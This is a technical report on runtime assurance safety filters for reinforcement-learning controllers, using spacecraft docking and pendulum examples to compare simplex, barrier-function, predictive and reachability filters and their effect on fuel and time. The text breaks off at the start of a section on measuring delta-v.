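# Safety Filters in Reinforcement Learning: What Runtime Assurance Costs in Task Performance, Fuel and Other Secondary Objectives

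## The parts of a filtered agent and the objectives it serves

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine within its safety limits while it operates. A filter between the controller and the machine checks each command before the machine carries it out, lets the safe ones through, and replaces or corrects those that would lead to a violation. The controller can be a person. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The automatic ground-collision system on his F-16 took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

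The controller is increasingly a neural network that learned its task by trial and error. A filter can keep the machine from breaking a speed limit or hitting an obstacle by changing some of the network's commands. Those changes also affect how well the machine does its task and how much fuel and time it uses. Most measurements of these effects come from simulated spacecraft, so spacecraft docking is the natural example.

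### How the controller learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and improves by keeping score. At each time step the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers that describes the situation. Its policy, the function that maps observations to actions, picks an action. The environment moves forward by one step and returns a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. A run from a starting position to some terminal condition is an episode, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

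$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy network's weights to increase the expected return. The method relies on what Hamilton (2022), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be described as maximising expected return. In practice, this means that training does not optimise for anything the reward leaves out.

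A random seed fixes the random choices in training, including the network's initial weights, the starting positions and the exploratory actions. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce one good policy and one useless one, so a single run is weak evidence about a method. Hamilton found that papers on safe reinforcement learning often reported results from only one seed, and he asks for at least five.

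Two algorithms recur in the experiments, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from actions that the current policy chose, so it collects new data after each round of updates. It also clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. SAC is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that a different policy chose, in practice past steps stored from its own earlier versions. It adds a bonus for entropy, which rewards varied choices, so it keeps trying combinations of state and action that it has seldom visited. Both algorithms train an actor network, which is the policy itself, alongside a critic network that estimates the return still to come. Only the actor is deployed. A filter that replaces some of the agent's actions disrupts on-policy and off-policy learning differently, so the choice of algorithm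 matters when training with a filter.

### The control loop

Without a filter, the policy turns an observation into an action, the plant (control engineers' word for the machine under control) executes it, and sensors measure the new state. A filter added between the policy and the plant takes the policy's proposed action and the current state, and outputs the action that the plant will execute. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the filter maps a state $x$ and a desired input $u_{des}$ to an actual input $u_{act}$.

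The filter's first priority is to keep the system within its constraints. Its second is to output an action as close as possible to the one the controller proposed, usually measured by the norm of $u_{act} - u_{des}$. Some filters hand control to a trusted backup when the proposed action fails a safety test, while others compute the nearest action that passes. In both cases, an intervention is a time step at which the executed action differs from the proposed one, and the correction is the size of that difference.

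The filter can work without information about how the controller chose its proposed action, but it needs the right measurements, which may differ from the ones the policy uses. Hamilton gives the example of an aircraft that flies from waypoint to waypoint. Its policy works best with the position relative to the next waypoint, since a policy trained on absolute coordinates would transfer badly to another place. A filter that keeps the same aircraft inside a fixed boundary needs the absolute position.

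Names for the parts of a filtered agent vary. The 2021 tutorial lists more than half a dozen terms for the controller that pursues the task, including "advanced", "nominal" and "complex" controller, and about as many for the one that steps in. "Secondary" is especially confusing because it can describe a controller or a goal. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025), an account of a US Air Force research programme on autonomous satellites, uses "secondary RTA controller" (RTA is runtime assurance) for part of the control system, while discussions of fuel or time use "secondary" for goals. To avoid confusion, this report uses the word only for goals. The learned policy is the primary controller, and the simpler trusted controller that a switching filter falls back on is the backup controller. Docking is the primary task, and low fuel use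 is a secondary objective.

### The docking task

The running example comes from Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. A 12 kg spacecraft, the deputy, starts at rest somewhere between 100 and 150 m from a target, the chief. It must come within 20 m of the chief at a relative speed below 0.2 m/s. If it is inside 20 m and moving faster than that, the simulation counts a crash, and if it strays beyond 200 m the episode also ends in failure. The observation consists of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, and the action is a force along each of three axes, between −1 and 1. (The paper prints the unit of that bound as m/s², but its equations divide the input by the mass, so newtons must be meant.)

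Two spacecraft in orbit do not move relative to each other as two boats on a pond would. For a chief in a circular orbit, and for distances that are small next to the size of the orbit, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations of 1960 describe the deputy's motion:

$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + \frac{F_x}{m}$$

$$\ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

$$\ddot{z} = -n^2z + \frac{F_z}{m}$$

The chief sits at the origin. The $x$ axis points away from the Earth, $y$ points along the chief's direction of flight, and $z$ is perpendicular to the orbital plane. The constant $n$ is the angle the chief moves through per second. It is 0.001027 radians in this task, so one orbit takes about 102 minutes.

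- The term $3n^2x$ pushes a deputy above the chief further up and one below it further down. Gravity weakens with height, while the outward pull of the rotating frame grows.
- The terms $2n\dot{y}$ and $-2n\dot{x}$ are Coriolis terms, and they couple the two directions in the orbital plane. A deputy that speeds up along the track begins to rise, and one that rises begins to fall behind.
- The term $-n^2z$ acts like a spring. A deputy to one side of the orbital plane swings through it and back, once per orbit.
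- The terms $F/m$ are the thrusters. Full thrust on one axis gives about 0.083 m/s², more than 250 times the push from $3n^2x$ at a height of 100 m.

The thrusters can therefore easily overcome the natural orbital motion, but doing so uses fuel. Without thrust, a deputy that starts at rest 100 m above the chief is about 155 m above it and 23 m behind after ten minutes. After one full orbit, it is back at its original height but some 3.8 km behind. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a deputy at rest directly ahead of or behind the chief stays where it is, and that one with $\dot{x} = \frac{n}{2}y$ and $\dot{y} = -2nx$ travels round the chief on a closed ellipse. The 2025 programme paper describes such ellipses as safe parking orbits, because a deputy can stay on one without firing its thrusters. Almost everywhere else, an unpowered spacecraft drifts. A backup that stops a spacecraft at an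 arbitrary point therefore has to keep using fuel to hold it there, whereas a car that has braked to a halt can stay put without using any.

Hamilton and colleagues advance these equations in one-second steps, with a first-order approximation, and impose a speed limit that tightens as the deputy approaches:

$$v \le 0.2 + 2n\,d$$

where $v$ is the relative speed in m/s and $d$ the distance in metres. At 150 m the limit is about 0.51 m/s, and at 20 m it is about 0.24. There is a further limit of 10 m/s on each axis, but it never comes into play inside the 200 m boundary, where the first limit is always far stricter.

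### Constraint, task and secondary objective

The speed limit is the constraint in this example. The filter must enforce it at every step, and no gain elsewhere justifies a violation. Docking is the primary task, which the policy is responsible for, and each episode as a whole either succeeds or fails at it. Fuel and time are secondary objectives. Using less of them is better, but a docking that uses more still counts as a success.

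Meeting the safety constraint does not guarantee that the agent completes the task. A deputy that obeys the speed limit throughout its approach can still cross the 20 m line at 0.24 m/s, which the docking rules count as a crash. To dock successfully, the policy has to slow the deputy by a further 0.04 m/s, which the constraint does not require.

The same quantity can be treated as a constraint or as an objective. In the tutorial's equations, fuel is an extra state variable that thrusting reduces, and a constraint requires that it never fall below zero. The programme paper treats fuel both ways. It lists a constraint that caps the total fuel a deputy may use, and a separate experiment trains policies over a range of weightings between fuel use and other goals, so that an operator can choose the balance during a mission. A filter can enforce the cap, but a policy that stays just under it may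 still waste fuel, and only the reward can train the policy to use less.

In the docking task, Hamilton and colleagues give a reward of +1 for a successful docking and −1 for a crash, for leaving the area, or for exceeding a maximum of time or control effort. The agent also earns 0.0125 for every metre by which it closes the distance. Some training runs add safety penalties. Without these, and before discounting, a successful approach that starts 100 to 150 m away earns a return of roughly 2.0 to 2.6.

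Fuel appears in that list only as part of a ceiling, so a docking that stays below it earns nothing extra for using half the thrust of another. Discounting weakens even the ceiling. In the PPO docking runs, $\gamma$ is about 0.989, so a reward or penalty 700 steps ahead counts for about 0.0003 of its undiscounted value, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. Early in a long approach, the metre-by-metre reward therefore makes up almost all of what the learner maximises. Discounting favours metres gained sooner, so this objective rewards saving time but barely rewards saving fuel. If a policy trained on this reward burns a lot of fuel, the filter is not the most likely cause.

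The filter's objectives include neither docking nor saving fuel. Its second objective, staying close to the proposed action, is an imperfect proxy for not interfering. If the policy accelerates towards the chief, the filter brakes to hold the speed limit, and the policy accelerates again, the thrusters fire in both directions for no gain, even though each correction may be tiny. A filter can also save fuel by preventing a burst of speed that the deputy would have had to brake off later. The definition of a filter does not determine whether it wastes or saves fuel.

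In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". This is a fair description of the design work, since one team can build the filter and another the controller without either having to fold the other's requirements into its own. But the executed trajectory may still serve the controller's objectives less well than it would have without the filter. The designers of the F-16 collision-avoidance system worried about this kind of interference. Their first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. One pilot remarked during its development that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

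### The Simplex architecture and its revival

The trusted backup came from software engineering and was only later used with neural networks. In the mid-1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute was working on systems that had to stay dependable while their parts changed. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described this work in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). In *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (1996), they attributed part of the problem to off-the-shelf components, which builders of real-time systems were adopting to keep costs down and which vendors upgraded on their own schedule.

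The Simplex architecture, which Sha, Gagliardi and others described in a 1996 report, pairs two controllers. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the plant, and decision logic switches to a simple, trusted one when the system is about to leave its safe region. Sha named a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", after this principle. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009), the reason for the design is that formally verifying all of a system's control software is often impractical. This motive had little to do with machine learning.

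Learned controllers made this frequent difficulty the normal case. A neural network has no specification that an engineer can check line by line, and proofs about its behaviour are hard to obtain. According to the programme paper, the Air Force team and researchers at Stanford did prove that a network trained for docking in two dimensions would eventually dock from anywhere in a bounded region around the chief, and that it would never crash. Hobbs and colleagues call this state of the art, and add that such methods work only for systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

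A proof of that kind also covers only one particular network. It has to be redone whenever the weights change, which rules it out as protection during training, since each of the PPO docking runs allows for up to 3,400 policy updates. A filter that works with any primary controller needs to be verified only once, and its guarantee holds throughout training, provided its model of the dynamics is accurate.

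The tutorial still advises leaving out the filter where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can exhaustively verify the primary controller. A filter adds expense and complexity, and it is another component that can fail.

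## Choosing a filter: when it intervenes and what it commands

The designer of a safety filter must decide how it will detect a dangerous action and what it will command instead. These two decisions are largely independent, and together they give four basic types of filter. All four use a definition of safety that is stricter than "no constraint is currently broken".

### Allowed states and safe states

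Write $s$ for the state of the system, $u$ for an action, $U$ for the range of actions the actuators can produce, and $f(s,u)$ for the state one time step later. Each constraint takes the form of a function $\varphi_i(s)$ that is zero or positive as long as the system meets it. For the docking speed limit, $\varphi(s) = 0.2 + 2nd - v$. The admissible set contains every state in which the system meets all of its constraints now:

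$$\mathcal{A} = \{\, s : \varphi_i(s) \ge 0 \ \text{for every } i \,\}$$

A filter that only kept the next state inside this set would often react too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but nothing can stop it in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) says the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can seem to violate nothing now and still make failure unavoidable later.

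The same thing happens at ordinary speeds. A car 9 m from a wall, moving at 6 m/s and able to brake at no more than 1 m/s², needs 18 m to stop. After one second of full braking, it is 3.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s and has still broken no constraint, but it hits the wall during the next second.

A filter therefore needs a smaller set, one from which it can always avoid a violation. A set $\mathcal{S}$ inside $\mathcal{A}$ is control invariant if

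$$\text{for every } s \in \mathcal{S} \text{ there is some } u \in U \text{ such that } f(s,u) \in \mathcal{S}$$

From every state in the set, some available action leads to another state in the set, so the system can stay there forever.

The ablation paper by Hamilton and colleagues gives a weaker definition, which requires only that $f(s,u)$ lie in $\mathcal{A}$. By that definition, the car 9 m from the wall counts as safe because full braking keeps it admissible for one more second. The filters in their experiments are stricter than the definition. The pendulum filter checks up to 100 steps ahead, and the docking speed limit happens to be control invariant in the full sense. The error therefore doesn't affect their results, but a filter built from the printed definition will react too late.

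Control theorists call the largest control invariant set inside $\mathcal{A}$ the viability kernel. For a car approaching a wall at speed $v$ and distance $d$, with maximum braking deceleration $a_{max}$, the kernel contains the states with $v^2 \le 2a_{max}d$, which is the stopping-distance formula. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues use this set to define a perfect filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They count an action as safe if every state it might lead to lies in the set. A perfect filter passes all safe actions unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. Most real filters use a smaller set, so they also block some safe actions. The fewer safe actions a filter blocks, the more permissive it is.

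With the docking speed limit, nothing is lost, because the admissible set is itself control invariant. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, proved this for a limit of the form $v \le \nu_0 + \nu_1 d$, provided that the thrusters can produce an acceleration of at least

$$(3n^2 + 2n\nu_1 + \nu_1^2)\,R + (2n + \nu_1)\,\nu_0$$

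where $R$ is the greatest distance from the chief. The expression adds the worst push from the orbital motion to the rate at which the limit falls while the deputy flies inwards at full permitted speed. With $\nu_0 = 0.2$, $\nu_1 = 2n$ and $R = 200$ m, it comes to about 0.003 m/s². The thrusters can deliver 0.083 m/s² on each axis, so the deputy can always slow down fast enough. (Dunlap and colleagues print the condition without dividing thrust by mass. Their own example has a limit twice as steep and a range of 10 km, where the expression gives 0.29 m/s², more than 1 N can produce on a 12 kg spacecraft. That worst case assumes a speed of about 41 m/s, which their separate limit of 10 m/s per axis rules out.)

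### Precomputed sets and simulated escapes

With explicit monitoring, the designer works out the safe set in advance and describes it with a function $h$:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\, s : h(s) \ge 0 \,\}$$

At run time the filter predicts the next state and evaluates $h$. Finding $h$ is the difficult part. One method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that only decreases while a given controller runs, so the system cannot leave a region where the quantity is below some threshold. Hobbs and colleagues apply this method to a damped spring whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. With their function, $V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2$, the region where $V \le 1$ is an ellipse that fits inside the allowed square and covers about 69% of its area. Some states outside the ellipse are also safe, but a filter based on the ellipse will keep the system away from them.

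With implicit monitoring, the filter has no formula for the safe set. It simulates what the backup controller would do from a given state and checks that the escape works. Write $B_k(s)$ for the state that the backup controller would reach from $s$ after $k$ steps. The implicit safe set is

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\, s : B_k(s) \in \mathcal{A} \ \text{for } k = 0, \dots, N, \ \text{and } B_N(s) \in \mathcal{S}_b \,\}$$

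$\mathcal{S}_b$ is the backup set, a region in which the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. It can be a circling path for a fixed-wing aircraft or the parking orbits around the chief for a spacecraft. Without the final condition, the check shows only that the system stays safe for the next $N$ steps.

The pendulum in the ablation study has an implicit simplex filter that is small enough to set out in full. An actuator must keep the pendulum within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. Episodes start within 0.8 radians of upright and at no more than 1 radian per second. Each time step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the policy can propose any torque between −15 and 15. The backup controller pushes against the lean in proportion to the angle $\theta$:

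$$u_b = \min\left(\max\left(-\tfrac{32}{\pi}\theta,\ -15\right),\ 15\right)$$

At every step the filter runs through this procedure:

1. Predict the next state under the proposed torque.
2. If the predicted angle exceeds 1 radian, reject the proposal and go to step 5.
3. From the predicted state, simulate the backup controller for up to 100 steps, which is 5 seconds. If any simulated angle exceeds 1 radian, reject the proposal and go to step 5.
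4. If the simulation stays within the limit to the end, or comes back into the range of starting states, execute the proposed torque.
5. After a rejection, execute the backup torque for the current state.

Suppose the pendulum leans at 0.7 radians and is falling outwards at 1.5 radians per second, and the policy proposes the full torque of 15 in the direction of the fall. The angle one step later is 0.91 radians, which is admissible. But the pendulum is then moving so fast that it reaches 1.08 radians after the backup controller's first step. The filter therefore rejects the proposal and applies the backup torque of about −7.1, which turns the pendulum round at roughly 0.76 radians.

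When the filter rejects a proposal, it can rely on the backup because it accepted the previous action only after successfully simulating the backup from what is now the current state. This only works if the filter starts in a safe state and its model predicts correctly. The shortcut in step 4 works for a similar reason. The backup has no damping, so it keeps the pendulum swinging instead of bringing it to rest, but it holds the swing below 0.9 radians if it takes over anywhere in the starting range. The range of starting states therefore serves as a backup set.

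Explicit and implicit monitoring are easy to combine because a backup set is itself a small explicit set. Hobbs and colleagues use the spring's ellipse as the backup set and recover a larger safe region by simulating the controller from states outside it. If the designer can find a larger backup set in advance, the simulation can be shorter. A very short simulation guarantees less when the backup set is far away. Dunlap and colleagues chose parking ellipses as the backup set for docking but simulated only 5 seconds ahead. Full thrust on one axis changes the velocity by only about 0.4 m/s in that time, so passing the check does not show that the spacecraft would reach a parking orbit. This matters little in their task because the speed limits are already control invariant.

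### Switching to a backup or correcting the action

Once a filter has rejected a proposed action, it has to execute something else. A simplex filter executes the backup controller's action:

$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if } f(s, u_{des}) \in \mathcal{S} \\ u_b(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula is the same for explicit and implicit monitoring. Only the test for membership of $\mathcal{S}$ differs. Designers usually add a buffer, so that the backup takes over when $h$ falls below some small positive $\varepsilon$. (The tutorial prints this activation condition as $h \ge \varepsilon$, which would run the backup everywhere except near the edge.)

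A simplex filter also needs a rule for returning control. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the proposed action passes the test again. A latched filter keeps the backup active until a release condition holds. The F-16's collision-avoidance system, for example, continues its pull-up until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. Dunlap and colleagues use latching only for faults or when an operator wants to pause and investigate, and leave routine protection unlatched.

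An active set invariance filter (ASIF) looks for the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. It needs a model in which the action enters linearly, $\dot{s} = F(s) + G(s)u$, as thrust does in the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. At each step it solves

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h_i(s) \cdot \big(F(s) + G(s)u\big) + \alpha(h_i(s)) \ge 0 \ \text{for every } i$$

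This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear conditions, and standard software solves it quickly. The conditions are called barrier conditions, and their first term, $\dot{h}$, is the rate at which the safety margin changes under action $u$.

The barrier condition comes from a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942. If $\dot{h} \ge 0$ at every point on the edge of a set, where $h = 0$, the system cannot cross the edge. A computer that acts at intervals will almost never sample the system exactly on the edge, so the condition needs to apply inside the set as well. The function $\alpha$, which is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$, makes this possible by letting the margin shrink quickly far from the edge, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. With the simple choice $\alpha(h) = \gamma_b h$, where $\gamma_b$ is a constant called the barrier gain,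 the margin can shrink no faster than exponentially, at rate $\gamma_b$.

The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every state in the set has an available action that satisfies the barrier condition. Two mistakes can prevent this. One is to choose a set that the system cannot stay inside because its actuators are too weak. For the car with unit braking, $h = 2d - v^2$ avoids this mistake, because full braking holds $h$ constant, so the program always has a solution. The other is to define $h$ by position alone, when it must also include speed. With $h = d$, the rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so no choice of action affects the condition.

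Pilone and Bucchioni (2026), in *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well*, ran into this second problem when protecting a keep-out zone around a satellite under inspection. Their barrier function compares the inspector's closing speed with $\sqrt{2a_{max}(r - R)}$, the highest speed from which it could still stop at the edge of a zone of radius $R$. Without a filter, 33% of episodes entered the zone. None of 2,000 filtered episodes did, which puts the true rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence. The test was in simulation, so it supports the barrier function more than the model of the dynamics.

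An ASIF can also work without a formula for the safe set. It simulates the backup controller and imposes a barrier condition on each point of the simulated path:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\varphi\big(B_\tau(s)\big) + \alpha\big(\varphi(B_\tau(s))\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \tau \text{ up to the horizon}$$

plus a similar condition that holds the end of the path inside the backup set. To find the derivative, the filter has to compute how a small change in the present state would shift every later point on the path, which means integrating a matrix of sensitivities along with the simulation. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call this type a backup control barrier function. Unlike a simplex filter, it never has to execute the backup controller. The backup serves only to mark out where the system may go.

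### The speed limit in one dimension

The difference between switching and correcting is easiest to see with numbers. Let the deputy fly straight towards the chief at closing speed $v$, and let $a$ be its closing acceleration, positive when it speeds up. Ignoring the orbital terms for now, the safety margin is

$$h = 0.2 + 0.002054\,d - v$$

At $d = 100$ m the speed limit is 0.4054 m/s. A deputy closing at 0.40 m/s has a margin of 0.0054 m/s. The margin changes at the rate

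$$\dot{h} = -0.002054\,v - a = -0.00082 - a$$

because the limit tightens as the deputy approaches. Even if the thrusters stay off, the deputy loses 0.00082 m/s of margin every second.

With an illustrative barrier gain of 0.1 per second, the barrier condition allows a loss of at most $0.1 \times 0.0054 = 0.00054$ m/s each second. The closing acceleration must therefore satisfy

$$a \le 0.00054 - 0.00082 \approx -0.0003 \ \text{m/s}^2$$

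The deputy has to brake slightly. If the policy outputs zero thrust, the ASIF applies about 0.0034 N of reverse thrust, a third of one per cent of the thruster's maximum. If the policy outputs full thrust towards the chief, the ASIF applies the same braking, since that is the allowed action nearest to the policy's output.

An explicit simplex filter with one-second steps checks where the deputy will be one second later. It will then be at 99.6 m, where the speed limit is 0.4046 m/s, so the filter allows coasting and any acceleration up to about 0.0046 m/s². If the policy proposes full thrust, the predicted speed is 0.48 m/s and the backup takes over. The backup that Dunlap and colleagues gave their explicit simplex filter picks the action that puts the spacecraft exactly on the limit, which here means accelerating at 0.0046 m/s². A backup that braked at full thrust would reduce the deputy's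 speed by 0.083 m/s in one second, far more than safety requires.

By the definition of Oh and colleagues, coasting in this state is a safe action. A perfect filter would pass it, and the ASIF changes it, so this ASIF is not perfect even though its set is as large as possible. The barrier gain determines by how much it falls short:

| Barrier gain (per second) | Highest closing acceleration allowed at 100 m and 0.40 m/s | Distance at which a deputy coasting at 0.40 m/s has to start braking |
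|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.0007 m/s² | 117.4 m |
| 0.1 | −0.0003 m/s² | 101.4 m |
| 1 | +0.0046 m/s² | 97.8 m |

A deputy coasting at 0.40 m/s would break the speed limit at 97.4 m. The filter intervenes $1/\gamma_b$ seconds before that, which is ten seconds for a gain of 0.1 and one second for a gain of 1. At a gain of 1, the ASIF permits what the one-second simplex check permits, because the two conditions are nearly the same with one-second steps. The time step also caps the gain at 1, since a higher gain would let the deputy overshoot the limit between two decisions. Below that cap, a lower gain makes the deputy brake earlier and more gently.

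In a case this close, the orbital terms can determine whether the filter intervenes. At 100 m directly above the chief, the outward push of 0.0003 m/s² slows the deputy just enough to satisfy the condition at a gain of 0.1, so the filter would let it coast. A deputy at the same distance and speed along the chief's track gets no such push and would have to fire its thrusters.

### Predictive filters, reachability and shields

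Implicit filters depend on one backup manoeuvre that somebody chose in advance. A predictive safety filter searches for a manoeuvre at every time step. In its usual form, it solves

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{k+1} = f(s_k, u_k), \quad s_k \in \mathcal{A}, \quad s_N \in \mathcal{S}_b$$

and executes only $u_0$. The remaining actions are the escape plan, and if the search fails at the next step the filter can carry on with the old plan. The search can find an escape that a fixed backup would miss, such as steering round an obstacle where the fixed backup only brakes. The price is an optimisation over a whole trajectory at every step. The method comes from model predictive control, which plans the main task in the same way. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, drew on that connection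 to deal with a different shortcoming. A system can meet every constraint and still wander about or oscillate, so they added conditions that make it converge, and tried them in a driver-assistance scenario where a car had to settle onto a reference path.

Reachability-based filters aim for the viability kernel itself. They compute, for every state, the smallest margin the system would ever have if the controller did nothing but avoid violations. In discrete time, this value function satisfies

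$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\varphi(s),\ \max_{u \in U} V\big(f(s,u)\big)\Big\}$$

where $\varphi$ is the smallest of the constraint margins. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ make up the largest safe set, and at run time the filter only has to prevent the system from leaving it. In continuous time the counterpart is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, from which the method takes its usual name. Solving it on a grid becomes impractical as states gain dimensions. A grid with 100 points along each of the six numbers in the docking state would have a trillion points. Kim and colleagues computed the exact kernel for a vehicle with a four-dimensional state and used it as a yardstick for cheaper filters. For larger systems, Oh and colleagues point to neural networks that approximate the value function, with applications that include walking robots and high-speed racing. An approximation, however, brings back the question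 of how far to trust the edge of the set.

A shield, in the strict sense, does the same job on a finite model of the system. The designer divides the states into a finite number of cells, lists the actions and records which cells each action can lead to. An algorithm starts with all admissible cells, deletes every cell where no action is certain to keep the system within the remaining cells, and repeats until there are no more to delete. The remaining cells form the largest control invariant set of the finite model, and each has a list of safe actions. Some shields apply these lists before the policy chooses, so that the agent picks only from safe actions. Shields suit problems that are already discrete, such as moves on a grid. For a spacecraft or a pendulum, the cells are an abstraction, and the guarantee carries over only if the abstraction accounts for everything that can happen within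 a cell. Many papers on reinforcement learning use "shield" more loosely for any filter that operates during training.

### Weighing the options

Dunlap and colleagues built all four basic filters for the same three-dimensional docking problem and paired each with an aggressive conventional controller. The spacecraft started 9.85 km from the chief, and all four filters kept it within its speed limits. The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, given as multiples of the fastest filter's time.

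| Filter | What the designer has to supply | Computing time | What replaces a rejected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | A control invariant set and a backup controller | 1.00 | The backup's action |
| Explicit ASIF | A control invariant set described by barrier functions | 3.25 | The nearest action that meets the barrier conditions |
| Implicit simplex | A backup controller, a backup set and a simulator | 11.31 | The backup's action |
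| Implicit ASIF | A smooth backup controller, a backup set, and a simulator with derivatives | 13.33 | The nearest action that meets the barrier conditions |

Simulating the backup takes most of the computing time, and solving the quadratic program adds comparatively little. The implicit filters simulated just 5 seconds ahead, and a longer horizon would widen the gap. Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit monitoring wherever a control invariant set is available. They suggest a switching filter where processing power is scarce or a simulation has to run faster than real time, as it does in training, and an optimisation-based filter for physical tests and operations. The explicit simplex filter also came out best of the four in the ablation study, which is a further reason to consider it for training.

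In many systems nobody can write down a good control invariant set, so the choice is between a very small explicit set and an implicit filter. Implicit filters are also easier to adapt. If the spacecraft's mass or an obstacle's position changes, an implicit filter needs new simulation parameters, while an explicit filter may need a new set. However, an implicit filter has to forecast the whole escape, and errors grow with the length of the forecast. All of these filters need a model of the dynamics, and none can guarantee safety if the model is wrong by more than the filter's buffers allow for.

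The filters differ in the backup controller they need. An implicit ASIF has to differentiate through the backup controller, so the backup must be smooth, and designers replace hard thrust limits with gradual ones. An implicit simplex filter only has to run the backup. The backup can even be an unverified neural network, because the filter checks each backup trajectory before relying on it and keeps the last one that passed. An explicit ASIF needs no backup in principle, but Hobbs and colleagues still advise having one in case a disturbance pushes the system out of its safe set and the quadratic program has no solution.

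Conservatism is harder to judge because it has several sources. The safe set may be too small, or the barrier gain too low. A third source, which Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup", affects every filter with a fixed backup. Such a filter tests whether the backup could rescue the system after the next action, so it can intervene even when the policy would have stayed safe. For example, if the policy is about to steer a car around an obstacle but the backup can only brake in a straight line, the filter will intervene when the next action would leave too little room to brake.

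Kim and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, which, like the pendulum filter, tests one step of the policy followed by the backup. A method called gatekeeper also tests longer stretches, and lets the policy continue if handing over to the backup would work at some point within its horizon. In the car example, it would find that the backup can brake safely once the policy has passed the obstacle. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. However, gatekeeper has to simulate the policy several steps ahead. For a learned controller, that means running the network repeatedly at each decision, and the filter is no longer independent of the controller it protects.

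A less conservative filter is not always better when people are involved. The developers of the F-16 system had to decide how late an automatic pull-up should begin. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Based on those flights, the developers considered a pull-up nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

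An ASIF acts more smoothly than a simplex filter because its corrections grow gradually as the margin shrinks. A simplex filter can jump from full thrust in one direction to full thrust in the other, and may do so repeatedly. Hobbs and colleagues note that such jumps can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. The abruptness depends on the backup controller, however, and in the speed-limit example a simplex filter with a well-chosen backup behaves much like an ASIF.

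The ASIF also has an advantage when there are several constraints, because it can put all of them into one quadratic program. With a simplex filter, designers have to decide which violation the backup should deal with first, so Dunlap and colleagues gave the distance-dependent speed limit priority over the other limits. Some constraints do not fit into a barrier function. The filter in the Air Force programme that Hobbs and colleagues describe enforces 14 constraints at once, on motion, power, temperature and nearby objects. It uses an ASIF for those that have barrier functions and a switching filter for the rest, including the cap on fuel use.

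In aviation, the rules may determine the choice of filter. The first published standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM, follows the simplex pattern, and a second version allows for other designs. A switch between two controllers, one of them simple and familiar, is also easier to explain to the people who must approve it or fly with it.

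## Measuring what the filter does to fuel, time and other secondary objectives

To measure a filter's effect on task performance and secondary objectives, an engineer needs a log of the state, proposed action, executed action and processor time at every step of each episode. The engineer can calculate several measures from this log, but they can conflict. For example, a filter that rarely intervenes can still change fuel use a great deal.

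### What to calculate from the log

Delta-v is the usual measure of fuel. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, calculate it for each time step from the thrust on the three axes. Over an episode it adds up to

$$\Delta v = \sum_t \frac{|F_{x,t}| + |F_{y,t}| + |F_{z,t}|}{m}\,\Delta t$$

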